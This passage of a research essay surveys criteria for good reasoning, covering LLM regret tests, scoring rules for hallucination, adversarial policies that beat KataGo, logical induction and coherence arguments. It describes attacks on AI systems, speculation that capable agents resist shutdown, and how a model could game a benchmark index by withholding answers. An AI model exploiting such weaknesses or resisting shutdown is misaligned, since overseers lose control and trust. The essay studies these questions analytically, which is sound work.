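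These failure rates don't describe current models, but similar tests continue. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Anyone can run these checks on a new model before the answers are known.

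### Regret in repeated decisions

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave language models the sort of repeated choice that the exponential-weights algorithm handles. In each round, the model saw what every action would have lost in earlier rounds and stated its probability of choosing each action. The instructions told it to use this history but did not mention regret.

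Regret per round usually fell when the losses were random, followed a steady trend or rose and fell in a regular cycle. It also usually fell when models played one another in repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms with proven guarantees.

An agent can learn slowly even if its regret per round is falling. In runs of 500 rounds with random losses, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as t^0.85, against t^0.60 for a version of exponential weights. At those rates, GPT-4o would need about 100 times as many rounds to halve its regret per round, and the algorithm about six times as many. To save money, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only each action's total loss in these runs, which seems to have worsened its results.

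They then looked for loss sequences on which the models would do badly. In one classic sequence, two actions take turns having the higher loss, which defeats the simple method of always choosing the action with the lowest total loss so far. GPT-4 detected the alternation and did well. But when they added noise to the alternating losses, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

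The same happened with an adversary that received the model's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. A model that always puts 0.9 on one of the actions loses 9 per round, while the better action loses at most 5 on average, so the model's regret is at least 4 per round. A model can keep its regret low by keeping its probabilities nearly even and changing which action gets the slightly higher one.

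Park and colleagues also trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, directly to minimise regret. These networks did well on both difficult sequences. But Hannan consistency requires low regret on every sequence, and the networks might do badly on others that the researchers did not think of.

A finite run can't establish Hannan consistency even for a single sequence. Park and colleagues knew of no principled way to test for it, so they checked whether regret per round fell in more than half of the steps and whether a fitted curve for total regret grew more slowly than t. A total regret of 0.1t + 1 passes both tests because regret per round falls at every step, but it always stays above 0.1.

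### Guessing when wrong answers cost nothing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is then dominated by guessing, because a guess earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while abstaining earns 0 either way. This holds however unlikely the guess is to be right, so a model can choose to guess without estimating that probability.

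In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence is that developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They doubt that adding a few specialised tests for false statements will help much while the main rankings still favour models that guess.

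Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, which is better than abstaining when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3, the break-even confidence is 0.75. At a confidence of 0.8, answering earns 0.2 on average, and at 0.7 it loses 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A model that can't compute a remote binary digit of pi should therefore guess if there is no penalty and abstain if the penalty is 3.

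Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and reports both accuracy, which does not penalize wrong answers, and a net score, which subtracts one point for each. Under the net score, the break-even confidence for answering is 0.5. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. In late October 2026, this rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

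The October figures show how much the scoring rule matters. Some of the numbers below are calculated from the published ones, so they are approximate.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when the penalty is more than about half a point. Neither model dominates the other, so someone choosing between them has to decide how bad a wrong answer is.

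A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model guesses too much. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, it should answer all of them, for an expected net score of 20. Every question it doesn't get right is then one it answered wrongly, so its hallucination rate is 100 percent. Testing whether a model guesses sensibly would require varying the stated penalty and checking whether the model withholds the answers it should as the penalty rises, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

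A separate reward for caution can also let a model score higher by withholding an answer it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 percent in its overall index and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5 percent. Suppose non-hallucination is 100 percent minus the hallucination rate, and a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and skips 10. These results contribute 8.36 points to the index. If the model then answers one of the skipped questions correctly, its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, and the contribution falls to 8.35. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem.

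### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

An agent can play far better than any human and still be easy to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, much as the rival in Putnam's argument runs the predictor it is trying to beat.

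Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the protected version with about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The adversary won 97 percent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far beyond human strength. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour each time.

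The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its wins reveal a specific weakness in KataGo, not greater overall skill. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without help from a computer, used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one new version. This is good evidence that this adversary's win rate was below about 6 percent, but it isn't evidence about other adversaries. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the same network, though KataGo searched more positions per move in those games.

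Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' approach of training on positions from known attacks. Another alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. New adversaries beat all three:

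| Defence | Adversary | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | New version of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

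In the gift attack, a new kind of trick, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't legally recapture. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, the usual training method, is the cause, because a program that learns mainly by playing itself may rarely meet such positions.

The nine-round defence illustrates the limits of testing. The final program usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, so a test against those adversaries would have suggested that it was safe. But the separately trained adversary, which used less than 5 percent as much computation as the defence, beat it in most games.

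An adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain compared with the result of perfect play. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go, so Tseng and colleagues also measure how much computation it takes to train a successful adversary. This standard is more realistic for a bounded player and resembles the time limit on traders in logical induction. By this measure, the defences helped somewhat when KataGo searched many positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that extra search also helped, with the adversary that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version winning only 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

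The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't settle whether someone could still beat the current version this way. The problem also appears outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar experiment with the fighting game Street Fighter, in which researchers fixed each trained program's strategy and trained an opponent against it. Programs that had trained against other learning players were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. But each program's new opponent eventually won more than half its games, so none of the programs had reached a Nash equilibrium.

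## Where the criteria agree and where they conflict

KataGo does very well if we judge it by its average results, and badly if we judge it by what the best opponent could win. The criteria in the earlier sections disagree for similar reasons, since they differ in their rivals, their cases and their measures of performance:

| Criterion | Rivals | Cases compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | All available rules | Every state, one at a time | Expected loss |
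| Coherence | Any bettor, or any other credences | Every logically possible world | Sure loss, or accuracy |
| Multiplicative dominance | A list of predictors | Every sequence | Probability given to the sequence |
| Logical induction | Polynomial-time traders | Worlds that proofs have not yet excluded | A trader's net worth |
| Hannan consistency | A list of experts | Every sequence of losses | Average regret |
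| BRIA criterion | A list of hypotheses | Rounds the agent actually plays | Rewards against estimates and promises |
| Bounded optimality | All programs for the same machine | Environments with given probabilities | Expected payoff |

They also differ in when the comparison must hold, how much computation the reasoner needs, and what would show that it passes:

| Criterion | Finite or asymptotic | Resources needed | What shows success |
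|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | Finite | Only enough to run the rule | A prior, positive in every state, that makes the rule best |
| Coherence | Finite | Logical omniscience | A probability distribution that matches the credences |
| Multiplicative dominance | Every length, up to a constant factor | More time than the rivals | A positive weight on every rival |
| Logical induction | Asymptotic | More time than any trader | A market of all the traders with a finite total budget |
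| Hannan consistency | Asymptotic | Enough to run every expert | A regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds |
| BRIA criterion | Asymptotic | Slightly more time than the hypotheses | Estimates that are not too high, and failed tests of rejected hypotheses |
| Bounded optimality | The machine's lifetime | The same machine, but a search by the designer | A comparison with every other program |

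### How many errors each criterion allows

Always forecasting a probability of 0 for heads is admissible. But if the coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, this forecaster's total squared error is 1,000, while an expert who always forecasts 1 has none. The regret stays at 1 per round, the highest possible, for as long as the coin keeps landing heads.

A forecaster can also have low regret and be dominated. Suppose she uses a Hannan-consistent method to give a probability for heads and another for tails before each toss, except that on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the perfect squares, she gives 0.9 to both. Her squared errors on each of these rounds add up to 0.82 however the coin lands. At most √T of the first T rounds are perfect squares, so the change adds at most 0.82/√T to her average loss per round, or 0.00082 over a million rounds. This goes to zero as T grows, so she is still Hannan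 consistent.

But on each perfect square, a trader can sell her one share in heads and one in tails for $1.80, and pay out $1 on whichever wins. It makes $800 in a million rounds without risk, and its winnings grow without limit. Perfect squares are easy to recognise, so the trader is efficient and exploits her prices. A forecaster who copied her but gave 0.5 to both sides on those rounds would score 0.5 instead of 0.82 whichever way the coin landed, so the original forecaster is also dominated. The BRIA criterion has the same gap as Hannan consistency. A BRIA can take a worse option on every perfect square without lowering its estimates, because its overestimates still average out to zero.

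Logical induction rules out errors like these but allows any errors on a finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a logical inductor that prices every sentence at zero on its 23rd day. On that day, a trader could buy one share each of A and not-A for nothing and be sure of collecting $1. A trader that bought a million shares of each would make a million dollars, but that is a finite amount, so the trader would not count as exploiting the prices.

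The proof is simple if each day's prices fit in a finite table, as they do in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm. Suppose some trader exploits the altered prices. A second trader can skip the altered days and copy the first on all other days, with the altered prices written into its program in case the first trader's strategy depends on them. Their net worths differ only by the value of the skipped trades, which is bounded, so the second trader exploits the original prices. Therefore, if no efficient trader exploits the original prices, none exploits the altered ones.

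The verdict on the spoiled forecaster therefore depends on how often she makes the error. The table assumes that her other forecasts meet all three standards:

| Rounds on which she gives 0.9 to both sides | Undominated in accuracy | Logical induction | Hannan consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The perfect squares | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Every tenth round | Fails | Fails | Fails |

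In the last row, suppose the coin is fair and one expert always gives 0.5 to both sides. That expert loses 0.5 per round, and no method has a lower expected loss. The forecaster loses an extra 0.32 in every tenth round, so her expected regret is at least 0.032 per round.

### From exploitation to regret

The second and third columns of that table are related by more than coincidence. If each outcome is known before the next round, prices that no efficient trader exploits must also have low regret against every efficient expert. Suppose the price is p, the expert forecasts e, and the outcome o is 1 or 0. A trader that buys e − p shares, or sells if this is negative, gains

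g = (e − p)(o − p).

The reasoner's squared error exceeds the expert's by 2g − (e − p)², where g is the trader's gain, so g is at least half of that excess.

The trader could still run up large losses before its gains arrive. To prevent this, it can start with $1 and multiply each order by half its current wealth. Each round then multiplies its wealth by 1 + g/2, where g is the round's gain on the unscaled order. For any x between −1/2 and 1/2, ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². Summing this bound over the rounds shows that the logarithm of the trader's wealth is always at least a quarter of the reasoner's total regret against the expert. A regret of 40, for example, would turn $1 into at least $22,000. If the regret had no upper limit, the trader would exploit the prices.

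When answers arrive promptly, a logical inductor's total regret against each efficient expert stays below some fixed number, whereas Hannan consistency allows it to grow as fast as √T. The fixed number may be very large, because it depends on how late the corresponding trader appears in the list. The argument for this bound requires the trader to settle one bet before making the next. If delays in getting answers grow without limit, even an optimal forecaster can have high regret.

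### Regret within a single game

The examples so far concern average regret over many rounds, but worst-case regret in a single game can also conflict with admissibility. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a game in which the agent chooses between a guaranteed 6 per step and a risky option that yields 10 per step if the environment helps and 5 if it doesn't. Both choices are admissible, but only the risky one minimises regret, because it can be at most 1 per step worse than the guaranteed option, while the guaranteed option can be 4 per step worse than the risky one.

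In another of their games, the environment first decides which of two situations the agent will face. In one, the agent can't avoid a possible regret of 2 per step. In the other, it can earn either 1 per step or nothing. A strategy that earns nothing there is dominated, but its largest regret is still 2 per step, so it minimises regret anyway. (These figures are before discounting.)

In both games, the agent can resolve the conflict by choosing a strategy that is admissible and also minimises regret. Such a strategy always exists in games of this type. The conflict is harder to resolve when the environment predicts what the agent will do. In the Newcomb-type problem, the choice that minimises regret earns the lowest possible reward.

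### Four standards for predictive systems

Polson and Zantedeschi prove a more general result about conflicting standards. They consider systems with four parts, each with its own standard:

- A forecaster gives the probability of the next outcome. It should be admissible.
- A test watches the data for evidence against some hypothesis. It should keep the rate of false alarms low even if the user can stop at any time.
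- A prediction set gives a range of values for the next outcome. It should contain the outcome with at least some chosen probability, such as 90 percent, and be no wider on average than it needs to be, compared with other sets from a given family.
- An online strategy makes a long series of forecasts. Its average loss should approach the lowest that someone who knew the true chances could achieve.

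The second standard is a betting criterion. The test's score is the money held by an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20, so a user can safely reject the hypothesis at that point. In a simulation with a true hypothesis, a test of this kind wrongly rejected it 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for an ordinary 5 percent test applied at five points as the data came in. For a single precise hypothesis, a test is undominated exactly when all its bets are fair, so no money is wasted.

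The theorem is that for any two of the four standards, some system meets the first and fails the second. For example, a forecaster that always gives a 0.3 chance of success is admissible under log loss, because any rule that does as well when the true chance is 0.3 must also always forecast 0.3. But it fails the standard of long-run average loss. If the true chance is 0.7, it loses about 0.950 per round, compared with 0.611 for someone who knows the chance, and the difference of 0.339 never shrinks because the forecaster never learns.

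In the other direction, Polson and Zantedeschi describe a system whose online strategy forecasts (S + ½)/(n + 1) after S successes in n trials. The strategy's average loss approaches the lowest achievable, but the system's forecaster reports the observed frequency, which is inadmissible. This conflict is weaker because one part of the system meets the long-run standard and a different part is dominated. It does support their practical point that a guarantee for one part of a system does not extend to the others.

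A variation on the perfect-squares example shows the conflict within a single forecaster. Suppose someone uses the (S + ½)/(n + 1) rule, except that on every round whose number is a perfect square they toss a fair coin and report either 0.1 or 0.9. Their expected log loss on those rounds is about 1.20 whatever the true chance is, and reporting 0.5 instead would reduce it to 0.69. So this forecaster is dominated, but those rounds are too rare to affect their long-run average loss.

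Polson and Zantedeschi stress that they do not claim the standards are incompatible in practice. Suppose the chance of success is known to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A Bayesian forecaster with a smooth prior over that whole range is admissible and reaches the lowest long-run average loss, and one can add a valid prediction set to it. The forecaster that always forecasts 0.3 fails the long-run standard only because its prior puts all its probability on one value. One could also rank systems by a combination of all four standards, but someone would have to choose the combination.

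### Reasoners as weighted pools

Under several of the criteria, a reasoner that passes can often be described as a weighted pool. The weights may be a prior over possible worlds, the wealth of traders in a market, or the influence of experts.

In one simple case, a betting market, Bayes' theorem and the exponential-weights algorithm all give the same result. Suppose two bettors have $60 and $40, and give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Each divides all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their probabilities, and the bets on the winning side share the whole pool in proportion to their size. Of the $100, $70 is on heads, so the market price of heads is 0.70. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor gets 54/70 of the pool, about $77, and the second gets about $23. Bayes' theorem turns prior weights of 0.6 and 0.4 into about 0.77 and 0.23, and so does the exponential-weights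 algorithm with log loss and a learning rate of 1.

In general, we have to check both that such pools pass the criterion and, separately, that every reasoner that passes is equivalent to such a pool.

| Criterion | What has weight | Do such pools pass? | Is every reasoner that passes such a pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility, with finitely many states and actions | States | Yes, if every weight is positive | Yes |
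| Coherence | Logically possible worlds | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplicative dominance | Predictors | Yes, if every weight is positive | Yes |
| Logical induction | Traders | Yes, if the market includes every efficient trader and the total budget is finite | Yes |
| Hannan consistency | Experts | Only if the weights change suitably | No |

The first two rows follow from the geometry of convex sets. The third has a simpler proof. If a predictor's probability for every sequence is at least 0.2 times a rival's, we can subtract 0.2 times the rival's probabilities from the predictor's and divide what is left by 0.8. The results are never negative and follow the laws of probability, so they define another predictor. The original predictor is therefore a pool with a weight of 0.2 on the rival and 0.8 on the new predictor. The same argument works for a list of rivals if we subtract a small enough fraction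 of each.

The remainder is whatever makes the sums balance, like the extra participant in the universality result for logical inductors. So Taylor's objection also applies to this pool.

The perfect-squares forecaster shows why the entry in the last row is "No". She is Hannan consistent, but she gives probability 0.9 to both heads and tails, which no weighted average of experts can do if each expert's probabilities for the two add up to 1. Exponential weights is one way to achieve low regret, but other methods need not resemble a pool.

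The resemblance is looser still for boundedly rational inductive agents. In Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, the hypotheses' wealth plays much the same role as expert weights, but the highest-bidding hypothesis alone determines the choice.

The weights also mean different things. A prior over states expresses an opinion about what the world is like, but a trader's wealth doesn't have to, since a trader can grow rich by buying the cheaper of A and not-not-A and selling the other, without any opinion about A. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one of the main differences between their method and ordinary ways of combining experts. In the limit, a logical inductor's prices are a weighted average over all the worlds consistent with its axioms, as they would be under a prior, but on any particular day the market is only analogous to a prior.

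### Needing more computation than one's rivals

Most of the criteria that work for bounded reasoners require a reasoner to use more computation than its rivals. For sequence predictors, logical inductors and BRIAs, this follows from versions of Putnam's diagonal argument, though a BRIA needs very little extra time.

The exponential-weights algorithm needs extra time only to run its experts, which takes very little time if they are fixed actions, such as "always take route A".

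The diagonal argument works only if a rival has enough time to run the reasoner and the criterion requires the reasoner to keep up with that rival even on a sequence designed to defeat it. Admissibility doesn't require this. Even the rule that always forecasts 0 is admissible, and it takes almost no computation.

Bounded optimality and the criterion for optimal polynomial-time estimators avoid this difficulty by averaging over a distribution of problems. A problem designed to defeat the reasoner then counts only in proportion to its probability, so the reasoner can be compared with rivals that are just as fast.

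## Can a non-dominance criterion specify good reasoning in advanced AI?

AI researchers could use a criterion for good reasoning as a design goal, as a prediction of how capable systems will reason whatever their designers intended, or as a test that a system must pass before they trust it. A criterion can suit one of these uses but not another. For example, the logical induction criterion would be useless as a test, because no finite record of prices can violate it, but it could still help a designer decide what to aim for.

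### A target for design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that developed logical induction, wanted a theory that designers could use. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's papers. Soares (2016) replied to the reviews in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* and explained the reasons for the research.

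Soares expects any AI with general intelligence to face problems where it can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. He doubts that people can make such a system's reasoning reliable without understanding the principles behind it. Engineers already use probability theory to analyse systems that are uncertain about the physical world, and MIRI wanted an equivalent for uncertainty about mathematics and programs. Soares even describes the whole problem of AI in these terms. A function takes an AI's next action and returns how good the world would then be, and the AI has to find an action that scores highly even though it can't compute the function.

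One reviewer objected that real AI systems will rely on heuristics, so the paradoxes that arise in logical systems won't affect them. Soares replied that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. Putnam's argument gives his reply some support because it also applies to heuristic predictors, but a practical system might never encounter the sequence constructed to make it fail.

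A theory can also expose a faulty design before anyone builds it. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. According to Soares, some earlier ways of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims treat these axioms as independent. If each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that a hundred of them are all true is about 0.00003. The probability that all of them are true is zero, so a reasoner using such a method can't consider what would follow if arithmetic were true.

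The strongest point in favour of MIRI's approach is that a single condition, that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner, produces calibration and many other desirable properties. MIRI's researchers already had one method that respected logical relationships, for example by giving mutually exclusive claims probabilities that add up to at most 1, and another, EvOp, that learned statistical patterns. The simple ways of achieving the two were incompatible, but the condition produced both. A designer who just lists desirable properties can't be sure that any system could have them all.

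Another reviewer wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably, not what happens in the limit. The reviewer's example was Q-learning, a popular training method that makes agents too optimistic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently 1 or -1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 with probability 3/4 and -1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning removes this bias by using one set of estimates to pick an action and another to value it. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

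The same reviewer pointed out that a system could meet one of MIRI's earlier conditions and still assign certainty to a claim it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. A system that missed some patterns entirely could be safer if it represented its uncertainty accurately. This seems right, and logical induction has the same weakness.

A reviewer also doubted that people would ever have a principled understanding of how practical AI systems reason. Soares agreed that this was the likely default, but hoped basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The reviewer has been right so far, since the most capable systems are large neural networks, and nobody derived their reasoning from a theory of this sort.

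Demski concludes more generally, from the history of logical induction, that a good enough account of approximation can make the original ideal less important. He had designed a prior over logical theories as an ideal for limited reasoners to approximate. When colleagues modified the prior, they noticed that the approximation had a desirable property of its own, and research on such properties led to logical induction. The probabilities that a logical inductor approaches now play only a minor part in the theory.

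He would like standards that limited reasoners can meet in full, just as a sorting program can be optimal in the computer scientist's sense. An unreachable ideal can be a bad guide, because copying only part of an ideal policy may make things worse. Demski doesn't think the complete class theorem lets us dispense with probabilities. An agent could in principle ignore priors and just look for changes that help in some state and hurt in none, but limited agents rarely find such changes, and they need probabilities to decide everything else.

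### Estimators that cannot foresee their own errors

The Alignment Research Center has looked for a standard based on arguments instead of track records. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical program G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). G resembles a proof checker, except that the arguments need not be conclusive. Its estimate depends only on the arguments it receives for a given expression, unlike that of a logical inductor, which gives more weight to traders that have succeeded in the past.

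Suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no information about the digits, G should estimate Y as 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, G should give the exact answer, 78.

Christiano and colleagues propose that G should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected them. Their simplest formal version is

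G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is part of Π. In the example, after seeing only the first proof, G must expect that its estimate after the second will be 90.5. A stronger condition is that G's estimate of any other quantity should not help it predict the error in its estimate of Y.

G could satisfy both conditions trivially, by detecting questions about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate, without reasoning any better about anything else. The conditions also give little help in finding G, because even the simplest equation they imply contains G's own program.

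Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing G's opinion of its errors with an average over a distribution of similar problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f)X] = 0.

They prove that f is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce the mean squared error. Accuracy is therefore a non-dominance criterion in which the rivals are f plus any multiple of X. For example, let Y be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b has the right average, but it isn't accurate with respect to a, because adding 2a reduces the mean squared error from 4 to 0.

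This version has problems too. An estimator that receives several arguments has to merge them, and the natural way to do this is to find the weighted sum with the lowest mean squared error. Christiano and colleagues studied this for the average product of many correlated, normally distributed quantities. Even with two estimates, computing the quantities that determine the exact weights is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. They conjecture that no other exact method would be efficient either. They found an efficient approximate method, but it only works for estimates that don't overlap too much.

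Merging can also produce absurd results. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of the products from every way of picking one entry from each row and column. If no entry is negative, the permanent can't be negative. But the accurate merge of three simple estimates gives about −0.002 for a 3 × 3 table containing one 1 and eight 0s. Another way of combining the three never gives a negative estimate for such tables, but it isn't accurate in the required sense.

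Christiano and colleagues consider the arbitrary choice of distribution perhaps the criterion's greatest limitation. Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators depend on a similar choice. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with any of the conditions they tried, though they find it plausible that a suitable one exists.

### A prediction about capable systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a standard that depends on who is judging. An agent is efficient relative to an observer, in some domain, if the observer can't predict the direction of errors in the agent's estimates or think of a plan that would serve the agent's goals better. Share prices are efficient in this sense relative to most investors, who know that many prices will prove wrong but can't say which ones are too low.

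The comparison class here consists of the alternatives the observer can think of, so an agent needn't be omniscient to meet the criterion. But the verdict can change when the observer learns something. For example, human experts could rarely have corrected KataGo's play until they learned of the ring attack.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to look coherent to us. Anyone can see that an agent wastes money if it pays a cent to have a switch thrown and then another cent to have it thrown back, so an agent that is efficient relative to people won't do this. Many writers on AI safety go further and conclude that a capable agent will act as though it maximises expected utility, and is therefore likely to seek resources and resist being shut down.

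Thornley (*There are no coherence theorems*, 2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it does not concern dominated choices. Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominance, but it assumes completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Thornley thinks that a capable agent might violate this axiom.

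Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such an agent seems easy to exploit. It could start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. It would then have lost a dollar, although neither trade went against its preferences.

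The agent can avoid dominated choices without maximising expected utility if it never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the album, which it is free to do because it never preferred the egg to it. Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can plan ahead.

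The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, which would make the agent's earlier refusal irrelevant. *There are no coherence theorems* replies in a footnote that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, namely that capable agents will in fact ignore their past choices. An agent that can protect itself by remembering its past choices has a good reason not to ignore them.

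A commenter found a problem with the policy. Suppose an agent turns down $10 to take a coin toss that pays $30 or nothing, and wins nothing. If someone then offers it $9, the policy requires it to refuse, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

Other critics thought the title misleading. One offered a small theorem about an agent that names a price for switching between any two possible worlds. Suppose nobody can profit by leading the agent through a cycle of trades. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. The theorem is about avoiding losses, but it assumes complete preferences, because the agent can price every switch, and Thornley points out that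 the conclusion falls well short of maximising expected utility. By the end of the exchange, Thornley and the critic largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

A more substantial objection is that decision theory concerns behavior, and an agent that sticks to its past choices might behave as though it had complete preferences. Thornley concedes that the agent would have to behave this way after enough varied choices, but thinks this could take a very long time or never happen. He adds that one can't tell from behavior alone whether an agent is making a mistake. An agent that pays to trade vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but not if it enjoys that sequence of trades.

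Rohin Shah had made a related point about goals, that any behavior maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the exact history the agent produces and 0 to every other. This resembles Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal if the set of environments is large enough. Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect advanced AI to become more goal-directed. That is plausible for an agent that keeps losing things it wants and can change how it chooses, but less clear for one whose preferential gaps don't cause it any losses.

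Limited resources could count for or against having incomplete preferences. Thornley's policy uses memory, because the agent has to keep track of what it has turned down. But working out a preference between every pair of outcomes takes computation, so an agent might sensibly leave many comparisons unmade.

We should still expect highly capable systems to make few errors that we can foresee. This prediction is fairly modest and compatible with many kinds of preferences, but it matters for safety. Soares warns that any sufficiently advanced AI will have reasons to correct its own irrationalities, so a safety measure that depends on an irrationality may not last. For example, if a system lets people switch it off only because it holds a false belief about the switch, better reasoning could remove the protection.

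### A test before trust

A failed test gives a system's developers an example to work on. Passing is harder to interpret, because every criterion relies on things that people have to supply, and most require little on questions that nobody ever answers:

| Criterion | What people must supply | What it requires when no answer ever arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | States and a loss | A forecast that some prior supports |
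| Coherence | A list of statements | Consistency with the system's other answers |
| Logical induction | Axioms and a time limit for traders | In the limit, consistency and no certainty either way |
| Hannan consistency | Experts and a loss | Nothing, since nobody can calculate the regret |
| BRIA criterion | Hypotheses and rewards | Nothing, since tests produce no reward |
| Bounded optimality | A machine, environments with probabilities, and a utility function | The best expected score, which nobody can measure directly |

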